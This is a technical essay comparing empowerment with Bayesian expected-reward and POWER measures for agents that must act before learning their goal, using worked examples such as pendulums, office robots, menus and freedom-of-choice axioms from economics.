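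An agent that maximizes empowerment will balance a pendulum without being given that goal, because near the top a small push in either direction leads to very different futures. At the bottom, gravity pulls the pendulum back whatever a weak motor does. Tiomkin and colleagues prove a general version of this by relating empowerment to Lyapunov exponents, which measure how quickly small differences in a system grow. Weak agents gain empowerment by seeking states where these differences grow quickly, provided they can control the direction of growth.

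The result depends on the motor being weak. Salge and colleagues report that in simulations with a stronger motor, the hanging position also becomes highly empowered, and the pendulum may stay there. Jung and colleagues concede that an empowerment maximiser would not hold the pendulum at an arbitrary slant if that were the task. They reply that balancing is the most natural task in this setting. This is fair for pendulums but offers little guidance where no task is more natural than another.

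### Estimating empowerment in larger worlds

In a continuous world, an agent that could set and read its position exactly would have infinite empowerment, because a real number has infinitely many digits. Rounding positions into bins avoids this but creates false differences in empowerment between positions. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2, with positions rounded to whole numbers. It appears to have more control at 1.5 than at 1.0, only because 1.5 is next to a boundary between bins.

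Most methods therefore assume some noise. *C-STEP* (2026), which develops empowerment for the safe control of mobile agents, shows that the choice of noise need not matter for a deterministic agent. If the added noise is small and the same in every state, it subtracts the same amount from each state's empowerment, so the ranking of states depends only on how widely the agent can spread its outcomes.

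A faster method approximates the effect of actions as linear and the noise as Gaussian. The problem then splits into independent channels, each with a gain gᵢ that measures how strongly actions affect one combination of state variables relative to the noise:

E = max of Σ ½ log₂(1 + gᵢPᵢ), with Σ Pᵢ ≤ P

P is a limit on the total power of the actions, and Pᵢ is the amount allocated to channel i. The "water-filling" algorithm gives power to the best channel until extra power would add just as much capacity in the next-best, then divides further power between them, and so on.

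This explains why the pendulum stays at the bottom. Suppose one state has gains of 4 and 1 and another has gains of 2.5 and 2.5. With a power of 0.5, the first state has 0.79 bits of empowerment and the second has 0.70. With a power of 2.75, the ranking reverses, and the first has 2.00 bits and the second 2.15. An agent with little power does best where one channel is very responsive, but with more power it can make good use of several moderate channels.

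Tiomkin and colleagues apply this approximation along the path the system would follow if left alone, recalculating it as the state changes. This let them use a half-second horizon with 500 steps, far too many for listing every sequence. Their agent balanced the pendulum after about 13 seconds, with a motor only about a tenth as strong as it would need to hold the pendulum out horizontally. It also balanced a pole on a cart, and a double pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint, this time without a ready-made balancing action. They assume that control is weak and that the agent knows the dynamics, at least locally. They doubt that their greedy rule could control anything as complex as a humanoid robot, and suggest combining empowerment with goals and with reinforcement learning.

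Another family of methods needs no model of the dynamics. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, train a neural network to look at the first and last states and guess which actions came between them. If q(a|s,s′) is the probability that the network gives to the correct sequence, then

I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + average of log₂ q(a|s,s′)

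Better guesses raise the right-hand side, which equals the true mutual information when the network's probabilities are exactly right. In the left-or-right example with 10% errors, a network that puts 0.9 on the more likely action gives 0.53 bits, the true value. An overconfident network that puts 0.99 on it gives 0.32 bits. A second network learns which action sequences to try, so that the estimate approaches the maximum.

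In small grid worlds, where Mohamed and Rezende could calculate empowerment exactly, their estimates correlated closely with the exact values (r² = 0.90). The method also works directly from images. However, a low estimate could mean either that the agent has little control or that the network guesses poorly.

Work in 2025 and 2026 has extended the measure to new kinds of agent. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) adapts the water-filling method to several agents whose actions affect one another, and lets the designer choose which parts of the state each agent seeks to control. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) develops an estimator called EELMA for agents built on language models. As a baseline, the paper also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash by giving it a careful definition of empowerment and asking it to score states directly,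 but the scores were consistently too high.

Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, describe a planner that makes long plans without a reward function. It calculates the probability that each policy will complete a subgoal without breaking a constraint, combines these predictions into longer plans, and uses empowerment to justify which goals to pursue.

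### Do living things maximise empowerment?

Klyubin and colleagues also meant empowerment as a hypothesis about nature, which Salge and colleagues call the behavioural empowerment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, evolution has produced organisms that behave as if they were maximising their empowerment when they have no specific goal. The argument is that natural selection gives too little feedback to prepare an animal for every situation separately, so a general drive towards control would be valuable, and it could keep working when the animal's body and senses change.

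This is the weak version of the hypothesis; a strong version would be that animals actually calculate empowerment, which Salge and colleagues do not propose for biology. In 2013 they considered the evidence for the weak version inconclusive and warned that the hypothesis may be too general to test except in particular scenarios. The pendulum experiments show that empowerment can produce behaviour that looks purposeful, but they are not evidence that it does so in animals.

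Some evidence comes from people. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* cites experiments in which participants in a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high. It also mentions Martin Seligman's work on learned helplessness, which suggests that people learn to avoid situations where their actions have random effects or no effect. These findings fit the hypothesis, but also the simpler explanation that people dislike failing and that tasks are harder when they have little control.

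*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) describes studies from the 1970s in which infants learned to kick or turn their heads to operate a mobile or lights. They kept doing this after they stopped watching, except for a quick glance to check that it had worked. This suggests they enjoyed the control more than watching the result. But infants who keep operating the same mobile are using control they already have, which is closer to effective empowerment than to seeking a state with more options.

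The same paper reports that children and adults are sensitive to both controllability and variability when they choose how to intervene in a causal system. This finding is closer to the formula, in which variety in outcomes counts only to the extent that actions determine them. But it falls well short of showing that people, let alone bacteria, act to maximise the number of bits.

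## Expected reward when the goal will be revealed later

Empowerment counts every outcome an agent can control, whether or not anyone might want it. The Bayesian alternative starts from a prior over goals, so an outcome matters only if some possible goal rewards it. As the office example showed, such an agent benefits from keeping options open only if it will later learn more about its goal. The difference comes from whether the agent averages over the possible goals before or after choosing the best policy.

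Let R be the unknown reward function and V^π(s, R) the discounted reward that an agent can expect from state s under policy π. An agent that never learns anything about R has to settle on one policy. The best it can achieve is

max over π of E[V^π(s, R)]

where E is the average over the goal prior. If someone tells the agent its goal before it acts, it can use a different policy for each goal. Its prospects before hearing the goal are then

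E[max over π of V^π(s, R)]

The expectation of the maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the expectation, because an agent that knows the goal can always use the policy it would have chosen without knowing it. The difference between them is the value of learning the goal.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the office robot's shortcut, pursuing the average reward function, works for any agent that never learns its goal. They were studying programs that watch an expert at work and infer the expert's goal, which usually leaves several reward functions possible. For a fixed policy, expected reward is a weighted sum of the rewards of the states. The weights measure how often the policy visits each state, and they don't depend on the goal. Averaging over goals therefore only replaces each state's reward with its average:

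E[V^π(s, R)] = V^π(s, E[R])

An agent that will learn its goal has no such shortcut, because its policy will change with the goal.

*Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* (2023), a short essay from a research competition, distinguishes "static" uncertainty, which never shrinks, from uncertainty that falls over time. It illustrates this with a version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get a box permanently stuck. Each box has to reach a target of its own colour, but the colour of some boxes appears only after two steps. A small trained agent waits to see the colour of such a box before pushing it. The essay shows this behaviour in one example and gives no success rates.

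### When waiting pays

Suppose a robot has one of two equally likely goals. Room Y gives a reward of 1 under the first goal and 0 under the second, and room Z does the reverse. Room X gives 0.6 under either goal. The expected reward is 0.6 in X and 0.5 in each of the other rooms, so a robot that will never learn its goal should go to X.

Now let the robot wait for one step, at a cost of 0.1, during which X closes. If it learns its goal in that time, it goes to the right room and ends up with 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Otherwise it has to guess between Y and Z, and it can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If the probability of learning the goal is q, waiting is worth

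0.9q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.5q

This expected reward is more than 0.6 only if q is above 0.4. A robot that thinks the goal has a 30% chance of being revealed should therefore choose X and get 0.6, even though X closes off both chances of earning 1.

If X stays open, the robot can return to it when the goal is not revealed, so the expected reward from waiting is 0.5 + 0.4q. Waiting is now the better choice whenever q is above 0.25. Being able to choose X later adds 0.1(1 − q) to the robot's expected reward, an amount called the option value of X. It falls to zero as revelation becomes certain, because a robot that knows its goal never needs X.

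The robot might instead get only a hint about the goal. If the hint points to the right room with probability 0.8, waiting for it and following it is worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. The delay is justified only if the hint is right more than 70% of the time. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, proves a general rule for such cases. If an agent receives a partial description of its goal before it acts, its best policy is the one that is optimal for the average of the reward functions that fit the description, weighted by their probabilities. This average covers the whole prior if there is no description, and reduces to the actual goal's reward function if the description is complete. Under this rule, the agent has no reason to randomise its actions as a hedge against misunderstanding, though Ollivier notes that the rule fails if the agent also wants to reduce the variance of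 its reward.

### Average optimal value and POWER

The expectation of the maximum also gives us a way to score states. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, call it the average optimal value of a state:

V*(s) = E[max over π of V^π(s, R)]

They start from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they adjust average optimal value to measure it better:

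POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[max over π of V^π(s, R) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent's choices can no longer affect. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In a dead end, the agent collects the same reward forever. That reward averages 1/2, so the POWER of a dead end is 1/2. If the agent can either stay or move to a second state and remain there, it will pick the better of the two once it knows the rewards. The expected maximum of two such rewards is 2/3, so the POWER is 2/3. Each further option adds less than the one before, and with ten states to choose from, all one step away, the POWER would be 10/11, or about 0.91.

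POWER also reflects how well an agent can use an option. Turner and colleagues consider a state from which the agent can visit a better one but must return after each visit. Its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is close to 2/3 for a very impatient agent but only about 0.58 for a very patient one, because the patient agent cares about the steps it must spend in the worse state.

For a patient agent, only losses it can't undo matter. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in either direction in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. The office robot can go from the corridor to the kitchen and back, so with γ = 0.99 their POWER differs by at most 0.01. In the earlier example, the corridor was a much better place to wait only because the order left the robot time for a single move.

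Both measures assume that the agent learns its goal immediately. An agent that maximised POWER while waiting for an order that might never come would put too much value on keeping its options open, like a robot that gave up room X when there was only a 30% chance of learning its goal. Turner and colleagues defined POWER for use in their theorems about which behaviour is optimal for most goals, not as something for a waiting agent to maximise.

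Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, do build average optimal value into an agent's reward. Their agent has a task already, and its designers want it to finish without doing needless damage, such as breaking a vase on its way across a room. They add a bonus for being able to complete an unknown second task that would start from wherever the first one left off:

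bonus(s) = β D(s) Σ F(i) V*ᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that the next task is to reach state i, and it is the same for every state. V*ᵢ(s) is the expected value of γ raised to the number of steps needed to reach i from s. D(s) is 1 if the present task has ended and 1 − γ otherwise, and β sets how much the future task counts. An agent that breaks a vase loses the bonus for every future task that needs the vase intact.

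For the office robot, with γ = 0.9, the sum is 0.92 in the corridor and 0.88 in the kitchen. If the robot locks itself in the storeroom for good, the sum falls to 0.25, because the storeroom is the only one of the four states the robot can still reach.

The bonus can give the agent an incentive to interfere with other people. If a person is eating some food, any future task that involves the food is about to become impossible, so the agent has an incentive to take the food away. Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent's state with the state that would have resulted from a default policy, such as doing nothing. The agent gets credit for a future task only to the extent that it could also have completed the task from that default state. They prove that in deterministic worlds this removes the incentive to interfere, and their agent stopped interfering in small simulated worlds. They leave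 open how to choose the default policy.

### What a taste for larger menus reveals

So far we have argued that uncertainty about the goal makes open options valuable. In economics, Kreps (1979) reasoned in the other direction in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*. He considered a person who chooses a menu now and one item from it later, and asked what we can infer about the person if they prefer larger menus.

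Kreps's theorem covers finite sets of items and needs three axioms:

1. The person can rank all the menus consistently.
2. A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains.
3. If adding some items to a menu doesn't improve it, adding the same items to a larger version of that menu doesn't improve that one either.

For example, if soup adds nothing to a menu of fish and steak, it adds nothing to a menu of fish, steak and pasta. A ranking satisfies these axioms exactly when we can represent it by

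V(x) = Σ over s of [max over b in x of U(b, s)]

Here x is a menu, b is an item on it, s is a possible future taste, and U(b, s) is how much the person would enjoy b with taste s. If we treat the tastes as equally likely, this is an expected maximum, up to a constant factor. The person acts as though they will learn their taste before ordering and then choose the dish they would enjoy most.

Someone who knew their future taste would value each menu by its best item, so a menu of fish and steak would be exactly as good to them as their preferred dish alone. If someone strictly prefers the two-dish menu to either dish alone, we can explain this as uncertainty about what they will want. The same explanation fits the person who would rather own a corkscrew. They never listed their possible futures, but such a list could have led them to the same preference.

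I think the theorem is weaker support for the Bayesian view than it first appears to be, because the axioms ask so little. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, give the example of a person who simply prefers longer menus, whatever is on them. This person satisfies all of Kreps's axioms. So would an agent that only counted the states it could reach, which is how an empowerment maximiser ranks its positions in a deterministic world. With three items, two different sets of tastes explain the preference equally well:

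| Item | Taste 1 | Taste 2 | Taste 3 | Taste 4 | Taste 5 | Taste 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Steak | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Pasta | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

With tastes 1 to 3, menus of one, two and three items are worth 4, 5 and 6. With tastes 4 to 6, they are worth 3, 5 and 6. Both sets of tastes rank the menus identically, even though each of tastes 1 to 3 has a tie for second place and tastes 4 to 6 have no ties. We therefore can't infer from the person's choices which tastes they expect to have.

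Dekel and colleagues fix this by letting menus include lotteries. Suppose a menu offers fish or a coin toss between steak and pasta, and we add a coin toss between fish and steak. The addition leaves the menu's value at 5 under tastes 1 to 3, but raises it from 4.5 to 5 under tastes 4 to 6, because someone with taste 5 would choose the new lottery. If later choices follow expected utility, preferences over such menus determine a single set of possible tastes.

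They also drop the axiom that larger menus are never worse. A person on a diet may prefer a menu without cake, and a negotiator may gain by giving up the freedom to back down. Long menus can also take more work to analyse, so a robot that has to compare ten thousand plans before it moves could benefit from having fewer.

In Kreps's model, a person chooses a menu once and then chooses once from it. Krishna and Sadowski's *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* extends the idea to repeated choices, such as how much to spend and how much to save. There, the value of a decision includes the value of the menus it leaves for later, much as a planning agent values an action partly by the state it leads to.

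### Where does the goal prior come from?

The main objection to the Bayesian answer is that it needs a prior over goals, which an agent without a task may have no good way to get. The choice of prior can matter a great deal. As Turner and colleagues point out, a dead end has the highest POWER of any state if the prior assigns probability 1 to the goal of being there. *Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* leaves the choice of prior as an open problem and, for now, recommends a diverse one that is fairly close to uniform.

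The usual noncommittal choice is the distribution with the highest entropy that fits what we know. If we know only that each reward lies between 0 and 1, this means drawing every state's reward independently and uniformly, as in the POWER calculations. If we also know that most states have negligible rewards, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a bell curve or a more sharply peaked distribution centred on zero. For planning problems, where a few states are goals and the rest have little reward, they suggest a distribution that puts most rewards near the top or bottom of the range.

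Ollivier describes several further priors that assume little about the task. In one, each state's reward is independent of the others. In another, states that tend to follow one another have similar rewards. In others, the task is to reach one random state, or several with different weights. Ollivier argues that a mixture of these priors has the best chance of covering the unknown tasks, and shows how to train an agent directly for average performance on such a mixture.

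However, a uniform prior depends on how the designer describes the world. In the office, a uniform prior over four goal states gives the kitchen a probability of 1/4. If the designer divides the kitchen into ten squares and leaves the other rooms whole, the kitchen gets 10/13. Daniel Filan, the host of the podcast AXRP, raised a version of this problem with Turner when he asked whether random goals should concern the temperature and pressure of the air or the position of every molecule. Turner answered that they should have the same form as the goals people give to machines, which are often about objects. This seems right, but it means the prior has to contain some knowledge of what people want.

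Designers can get some of that knowledge from experience. The household robots that prepared for their next task learned from examples drawn from the true task distribution. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) describes an agent that faces a series of related problems, uses the first few to estimate how they vary, and takes that estimate as its prior for the rest. This works well for a robot that gets similar orders every day, but it helps less on the robot's first day or when an order is unlike all the others.

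Where such experience is missing, training on made-up tasks can still help. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes methods that train on random reward functions in the hope that these are varied enough to cover the real ones. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarises experiments in which Touati and colleagues trained agents on reward-free data from simulated control problems, using tasks drawn from a prior. On new tasks, the agents performed about 80% as well as the best methods trained on each task alone. This shows that a crude prior can prepare an agent to compute a good policy quickly, but not that it would help an agent decide where to wait, since the agents didn't have to choose a position before the task arrived.

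The size of the error in an agent's prior limits how much reward the agent can lose because of it. Suppose total reward lies between 0 and 1, and the prior gives the probability of every set of goals to within ε. The expected reward of each policy is then off by at most ε, so an agent that chooses its policy using the wrong prior loses at most 2ε in expected reward compared with using the true prior. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors* proves bounds for agents that also learn as they act. These bounds hold for any pair of true and assumed priors, however complicated the agent's choices are.

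The agent's decision is often less sensitive to the goal prior than such bounds suggest, especially when the agent will learn its goal. If the office robot has time for one move after its order, the corridor is the best place to wait unless the goal prior gives the storeroom a probability above 10/11. If the order will never come, the best room changes whenever a different job becomes the most likely. A robot that is certain to learn its goal after one step should wait instead of entering X, Y or Z as long as each goal has a probability of at least 10%. For these robots, estimating the chance that the goal will be revealed matters more than getting the goal prior exactly right.

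Turner gives another reason for optimism in his interview: an agent that is better able to pursue one goal tends to be better able to pursue others. An agent that has been destroyed can't pursue any goal, and one that can move faster is better at many of them. In experiments on relatively large simulated environments, Turner and colleagues found that an agent could avoid side effects by preserving its ability to pursue just one automatically generated goal. I expect this to work less well when goals compete for the same resources, since flour saved for one recipe can't be used in another.

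A goal prior also has to put different goals on a common scale. If the first goal in the three-room example gave a reward of 3 in room Y instead of 1, the average reward in Y would be 1.5, and a robot that never learned its goal would go there instead of to X. Tripling a goal's rewards has the same effect on the agent's choices as tripling its probability relative to the others. For this reason, someone's choices between menus may not be enough to recover their goal prior. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, notes that standard models of flexibility can't separate what a person might want from how likely they think they are to want it. Sadowski addresses this by letting a person's choice of menu depend on observable circumstances, such as the weather. A designer who distrusts all of these methods can drop the prior and prepare for the worst possible goal, but that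 approach has its own problems.

### When the world is uncertain too

An agent may have to learn how its world works at the same time as it learns its goal. The standard model for this is the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the agent's belief b, a probability distribution over possible reward functions and transition probabilities, becomes part of the state. The agent then plans over pairs of physical states and beliefs:

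V(s, b) = max over a of [r(s, b) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a, b) V(s′, b′)]

Here r(s, b) is the reward the agent expects in s, given its belief b, and P(s′|s, a, b) is its probability of reaching s′ after action a. The new belief b′ comes from updating b with Bayes' rule after the move. If rewards also carry information, the sum must run over the possible rewards too. Because b′ appears in the equation, the agent values an action partly for the information it provides. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, explain that planning one step at a time still works when part of the state is hidden because the belief contains everything in the agent's history that bears on the future.

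In this model, the agent can sometimes discover its goal without being told. *Beyond Markovian* (2025) describes an agent at the top of a tree whose path forks T times, leading to 2^T endpoints. One endpoint, unknown to the agent, gives a reward of 1, and the agent can return to the top after each attempt. The paper calculates that the best policy based only on the agent's current position receives an average reward of 1/2^T, or about 0.001 for ten forks. A Bayes-adaptive agent rules out each endpoint that fails and eventually receives 1. When planning, it can also weigh mistakes it can't undo, such as getting locked in the storeroom, against what it might learn.

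*EUBRL* (2025) notes that exact planning is typically computationally intractable because there are too many combinations of state and belief to list. One common shortcut is to average the possible worlds and goals into a single one, plan as though the present belief will never change, and replan after each new observation. In the three-room example, a robot using this shortcut would go straight to room X for 0.6, even if it were certain to hear its goal one step later and could have earned 0.9 by waiting.

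## Where the two measures disagree

Empowerment and expected reward often agree about which of two states is better. Suppose one of N end states is the goal, with each equally likely. The agent learns which one is the goal and then acts once, earning a reward of 1 if it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. If its actions always work and it can reach k of the end states, its expected reward is k/N and its empowerment is log₂ k bits. Both rise with k, so they rank states in the same order. With 16 end states, for example, a state that leads to four of them has an expected reward of 1/4 and 2 bits of empowerment, and one that leads to eight has 1/2 and 3 bits.

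### Unreliable actions

When actions can fail, the agent's best choice for each goal g is the action most likely to reach it. Its expected reward before hearing the goal is

V(s) = (1/N) Σ over g of [max over a of p(g|s,a)]

If the agent's actions made no difference, the sum would be 1 and the agent would succeed with probability 1/N. The sum is therefore the factor by which the agent's control multiplies its chance of success.

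The logarithm of this sum already has a name in computer security. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, wanted to know how much an eavesdropper could learn from clues such as the timing of the packets that carry someone's keystrokes. Their measure, maximal leakage, takes the secret that the clue helps most with. A leak of ℓ bits can multiply the eavesdropper's chance of guessing a secret correctly by up to 2 to the power ℓ, and never by more. They prove that it equals

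L = log₂ Σ over y of [max over x of p(y|x)]

where x is what goes into the channel and y is what comes out. If we treat actions as inputs and end states as outputs, L is log₂(N × V).

Issa and colleagues also prove that maximal leakage is never below channel capacity. An agent with E bits of empowerment therefore succeeds with probability at least 2^E/N. When actions always work, it succeeds with exactly that probability, but noise lowers empowerment faster than it lowers leakage. The robot whose turns go wrong one time in ten has 0.53 bits of empowerment and 0.85 bits of leakage. If four turns in ten go wrong, it has 0.03 bits of empowerment and 0.26 bits of leakage.

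The measures differ because capacity is how much a sender can communicate reliably over many uses of a channel, by spreading each message across those uses so that the receiver can correct errors. Leakage is how much the channel improves a single guess, even an unreliable one. An agent with one order and one attempt to carry it out is in the same position as an eavesdropper with one guess, because it has no later attempts in which to correct errors.

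This can reverse the ranking of two states. From state A, the agent can reach either of two ends with certainty. From state B, each of its four actions reaches a different end with probability 0.6 and otherwise leads to one of the other three at random. A has 1 bit of empowerment and an expected reward of 2/N, while B has only 0.40 bits but an expected reward of 2.4/N. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore goes to A, and one that maximises expected reward goes to B. If there are only four possible ends, the first agent succeeds half the time and the second 60% of the time. The two agents disagree whenever B's actions work between 50% and about 81% of the time.

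An agent's empowerment also sets an upper limit on its chance of success. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive this limit from Fano's inequality, which relates information to the probability of guessing wrongly. With four equally likely ends, an agent with 1 bit of empowerment has a chance of success between 0.50 and 0.81, and one with 0.40 bits has a chance between 0.33 and 0.60. State A is at the bottom of its range and state B is at the top.

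Someone might still prefer A because it is reliable. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues discuss individual power, a measure Heitzig and Potham proposed for assessing how well people can achieve their goals. It raises the probability of attaining each goal to a power ζ, adds the results and takes the logarithm. With ζ = 1, no discounting and the best action for each goal, individual power equals maximal leakage. Heitzig and Potham require ζ to be above 1, so that reliable success counts for more. With ζ = 2, the sum is 2 for A and 1.44 for B, and A scores higher for any ζ above about 1.36.

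Expected reward can also favour reliability if mistakes carry a penalty. Suppose there are four ends, the agent may decline to act, and reaching the wrong end gives a reward of −c. State A is still worth 0.5, because the agent declines whenever it can't reach the goal. Trying from B is worth 0.6 − 0.4c, so A is better if c is more than 0.25. A penalty seems a better way to express caution than a fixed exponent, because it can be smaller for taking the wrong cup than for unlocking the wrong door.

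Random environments give some idea of how often the measures disagree. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 of them, each with 50 states. In every state, the agent had eight actions, each with random probabilities of leading to five outcomes, any of which could be the goal. They ranked the states by empowerment and by a score that always rises with the average probability of success. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) averaged 0.58, so the two rankings agreed on about 79% of pairs of states. This set-up favours agreement, because every option is useful for at least one goal.

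### Attitudes to risk

Even when every action works, the measures can disagree about gambles. Suppose an agent can move to a state with four options or flip a coin that gives it one option or 16. Averaging empowerment over the two results, as the greedy rule from earlier does, gives 2 bits for both choices. Expected reward depends on the goal prior. If the goal is a single end state, the agent succeeds with probability 4/N without the coin and 8.5/N with it, so it should flip. If instead every option has its own reward, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the best of k options is worth k/(k + 1) on average. The four certain options are worth 0.80 and the coin flip 0.72, so the agent should not flip.

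| How the agent values options | Four options for certain | One or 16 options | Larger number that would make the flip equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One end state is the goal | 4/N | 8.5/N | 7 |
| Mean empowerment | 2 bits | 2 bits | 16 |
| Independent uniform rewards | 0.80 | 0.72 | None |

With uniform rewards, no number of options can compensate for a 50% risk of having only one. One option is worth 0.5 and a million are worth less than 1, so a coin flip between one option and many is always worth less than 0.75. With a single target, the millionth option adds as much value as the second, because either might be the target.

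Empowerment falls between these cases, and a goal prior can reproduce it. If each option's reward comes independently from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve whose upper tail shrinks roughly exponentially, the expected best of k rewards is a constant plus a multiple of log₂ k. An agent with this prior would rank all such gambles exactly as an agent that maximises mean empowerment does. In a world where actions always work and the agent chooses once, using empowerment is therefore equivalent to adopting this prior, which treats all end states alike and gives a few of them very large rewards.

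### Options that nobody wants

Treating all end states alike is reasonable only if the agent can't tell which of them might matter. *Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* gives an example from its version of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. A person is in a corner with a box and can't get it out without help. A helper, which can act for only five steps, can push the box up into a large room or right into a corridor. The person could later put the box in any of eight places in the room but only two or three in the corridor, though these include the target the person wants to use. Once the box is in the room, the person can never move it to the corridor.

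Counting places gives 3 bits for the room and at most 1.58 for the corridor, so a helper that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the room. A helper that maximised expected reward under a uniform prior over the 11 places would also choose the room, which would contain the target with probability 8/11. A helper that maximises expected reward chooses the corridor only if its prior gives the corridor more than half of the probability. It makes the right choice because it knows something about targets, and maximising expected reward lets it use that knowledge.

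Empowerment can also be high when an agent can't achieve any of its goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a person who has four possible goals and a board of seven switches that are irrelevant to all of them. The person has three steps in which to act, and a robot can let them use either the switches or the routes to the goals, but not both. If the switches work, the person can flip one of the seven or do nothing at each step, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible paths, or 9 bits of empowerment. If the routes work, the person can reach one of the four goals at one of three times, or reach none, which gives 13 paths, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore make every goal unattainable.

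This example counts whole paths, but the result is the same with the original definition, which counts only final states. Three steps are enough to put the switches in 64 different arrangements, or 6 bits. When the goals respond, only five final states are possible (the four goals and the starting state), or 2.32 bits. Adding more switches widens the gap without limit. Real environments contain many details that, like the switches, don't matter to people's goals. For example, people care whether a room is clean but not where each particle of dust is.

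Economists met the same problem when they tried to measure freedom of choice. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for ranking menus by the freedom they offer:

1. All menus with a single item offer the same freedom.
2. A menu of two items offers more freedom than either item alone.
3. Adding the same new item to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

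The only ranking that satisfies all three axioms orders menus by the number of items on them. Empowerment ranks menus the same way if the person always gets the item they choose. In *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, van Hees (2004) reports that Pattanaik and Xu saw this result as a kind of impossibility theorem. They thought the counting rule was too naive to be right, so at least one axiom had to be rejected or weakened.

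Amartya Sen replied that the basic mistake was to ignore preferences. A menu of three terrible meals should not count as offering more freedom than a menu of two good ones. But adding preferences to a freedom ranking afterwards is difficult. *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice* shows that the combined ranking is fully transitive only if the person's preferences already agree with the freedom ranking. Otherwise, the combined ranking can treat menus X and Y as equally good, and Y and Z as equally good, but put X above Z.

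A goal prior avoids this difficulty because it gives every menu a single number. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, describes Kenneth Arrow's proposal to assign a probability to each set of tastes a person might have and average the value of the best item on the menu across those possible tastes, which is the expected maximum from the previous section. Foster notes that if every possible ordering of the items is equally likely, Arrow's method can reduce to counting them. When the person knows nothing about their future tastes, the method treats every option alike, as the uniform prior does in Sokoban.

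Foster also describes a ranking that needs a list of possible preferences but no probabilities. One menu offers at least as much "effective freedom" as another if its best item is at least as good under every preference on the list. By this rule, the office robot that has one move after hearing its order should wait in the corridor rather than the kitchen, whatever the probabilities, because the corridor is at least as good for all three jobs. But the rule can't rank the corridor against the storeroom, because the sticking door makes the storeroom better for one job and the corridor better for the other two. It can't rank A against B either.

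Van Hees defends defining freedom without reference to preferences, but accepts that preferences matter to how valuable freedom is. This distinction is useful for empowerment too. A measure of how much an agent can influence may reasonably count the switches, but an agent deciding where to wait needs to know what its influence is worth, which requires some information about goals.

### Near-duplicates and the description of states

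Counting also ignores how similar the options are, which is a weakness even when every option is desirable. Pattanaik and Xu considered a traveller who has either a train or a blue car. By the first axiom, these two menus offer the same freedom. If we add a red car to both, the third axiom requires that they remain equal, so a train and a red car offer no more freedom than two cars that differ only in colour. An agent whose states include the colour of its car would likewise have 1 bit of empowerment with either pair.

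Van Hees shows that contradictions arise from some natural ways of repairing the ranking by measuring how different the options are. Suppose a menu can include holidays of one, two, three or four weeks. We might measure how much a new option differs from a menu by comparing it with the most similar option already there. If two menus offer equal freedom, the new option should add more freedom to the menu it differs from more. If one menu already offers more freedom, it should still do so after the option is added to both, unless the option differs more from the other menu.

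A menu that offers only a one-week holiday ties with a menu that offers only a four-week holiday. Adding a three-week holiday to both puts the first menu ahead, because three weeks differs more from one than from four. Adding a two-week holiday to both then keeps it ahead, because two weeks differs by one week from the closest option on each menu. Holidays of one, two and three weeks therefore offer more freedom than holidays of two, three and four. But adding the two-week holiday before the three-week one gives the opposite result by the same reasoning. Van Hees proves a similar contradiction for a rule that uses the least similar option.

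A goal prior can represent similarity by making the rewards of similar options depend on each other. Suppose the rewards for taking the train and for driving are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and a car's colour doesn't affect its reward. Then the expected reward of the better option is 1/2 for two cars of different colours and 2/3 for a train and a car. If there is a 10% chance that colour matters as much as the difference between train and car, the value for the two cars rises to about 0.52. Each set of options gets a single number, its expected maximum reward, so the order in which we add options can't change the ranking.

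This repair requires someone to specify how similar the rewards are. Under a prior that gives every state an independent reward, the two cars are worth 2/3, the same as the train and the car. Replacing counting with a formula based on that prior therefore doesn't solve the problem with duplicates.

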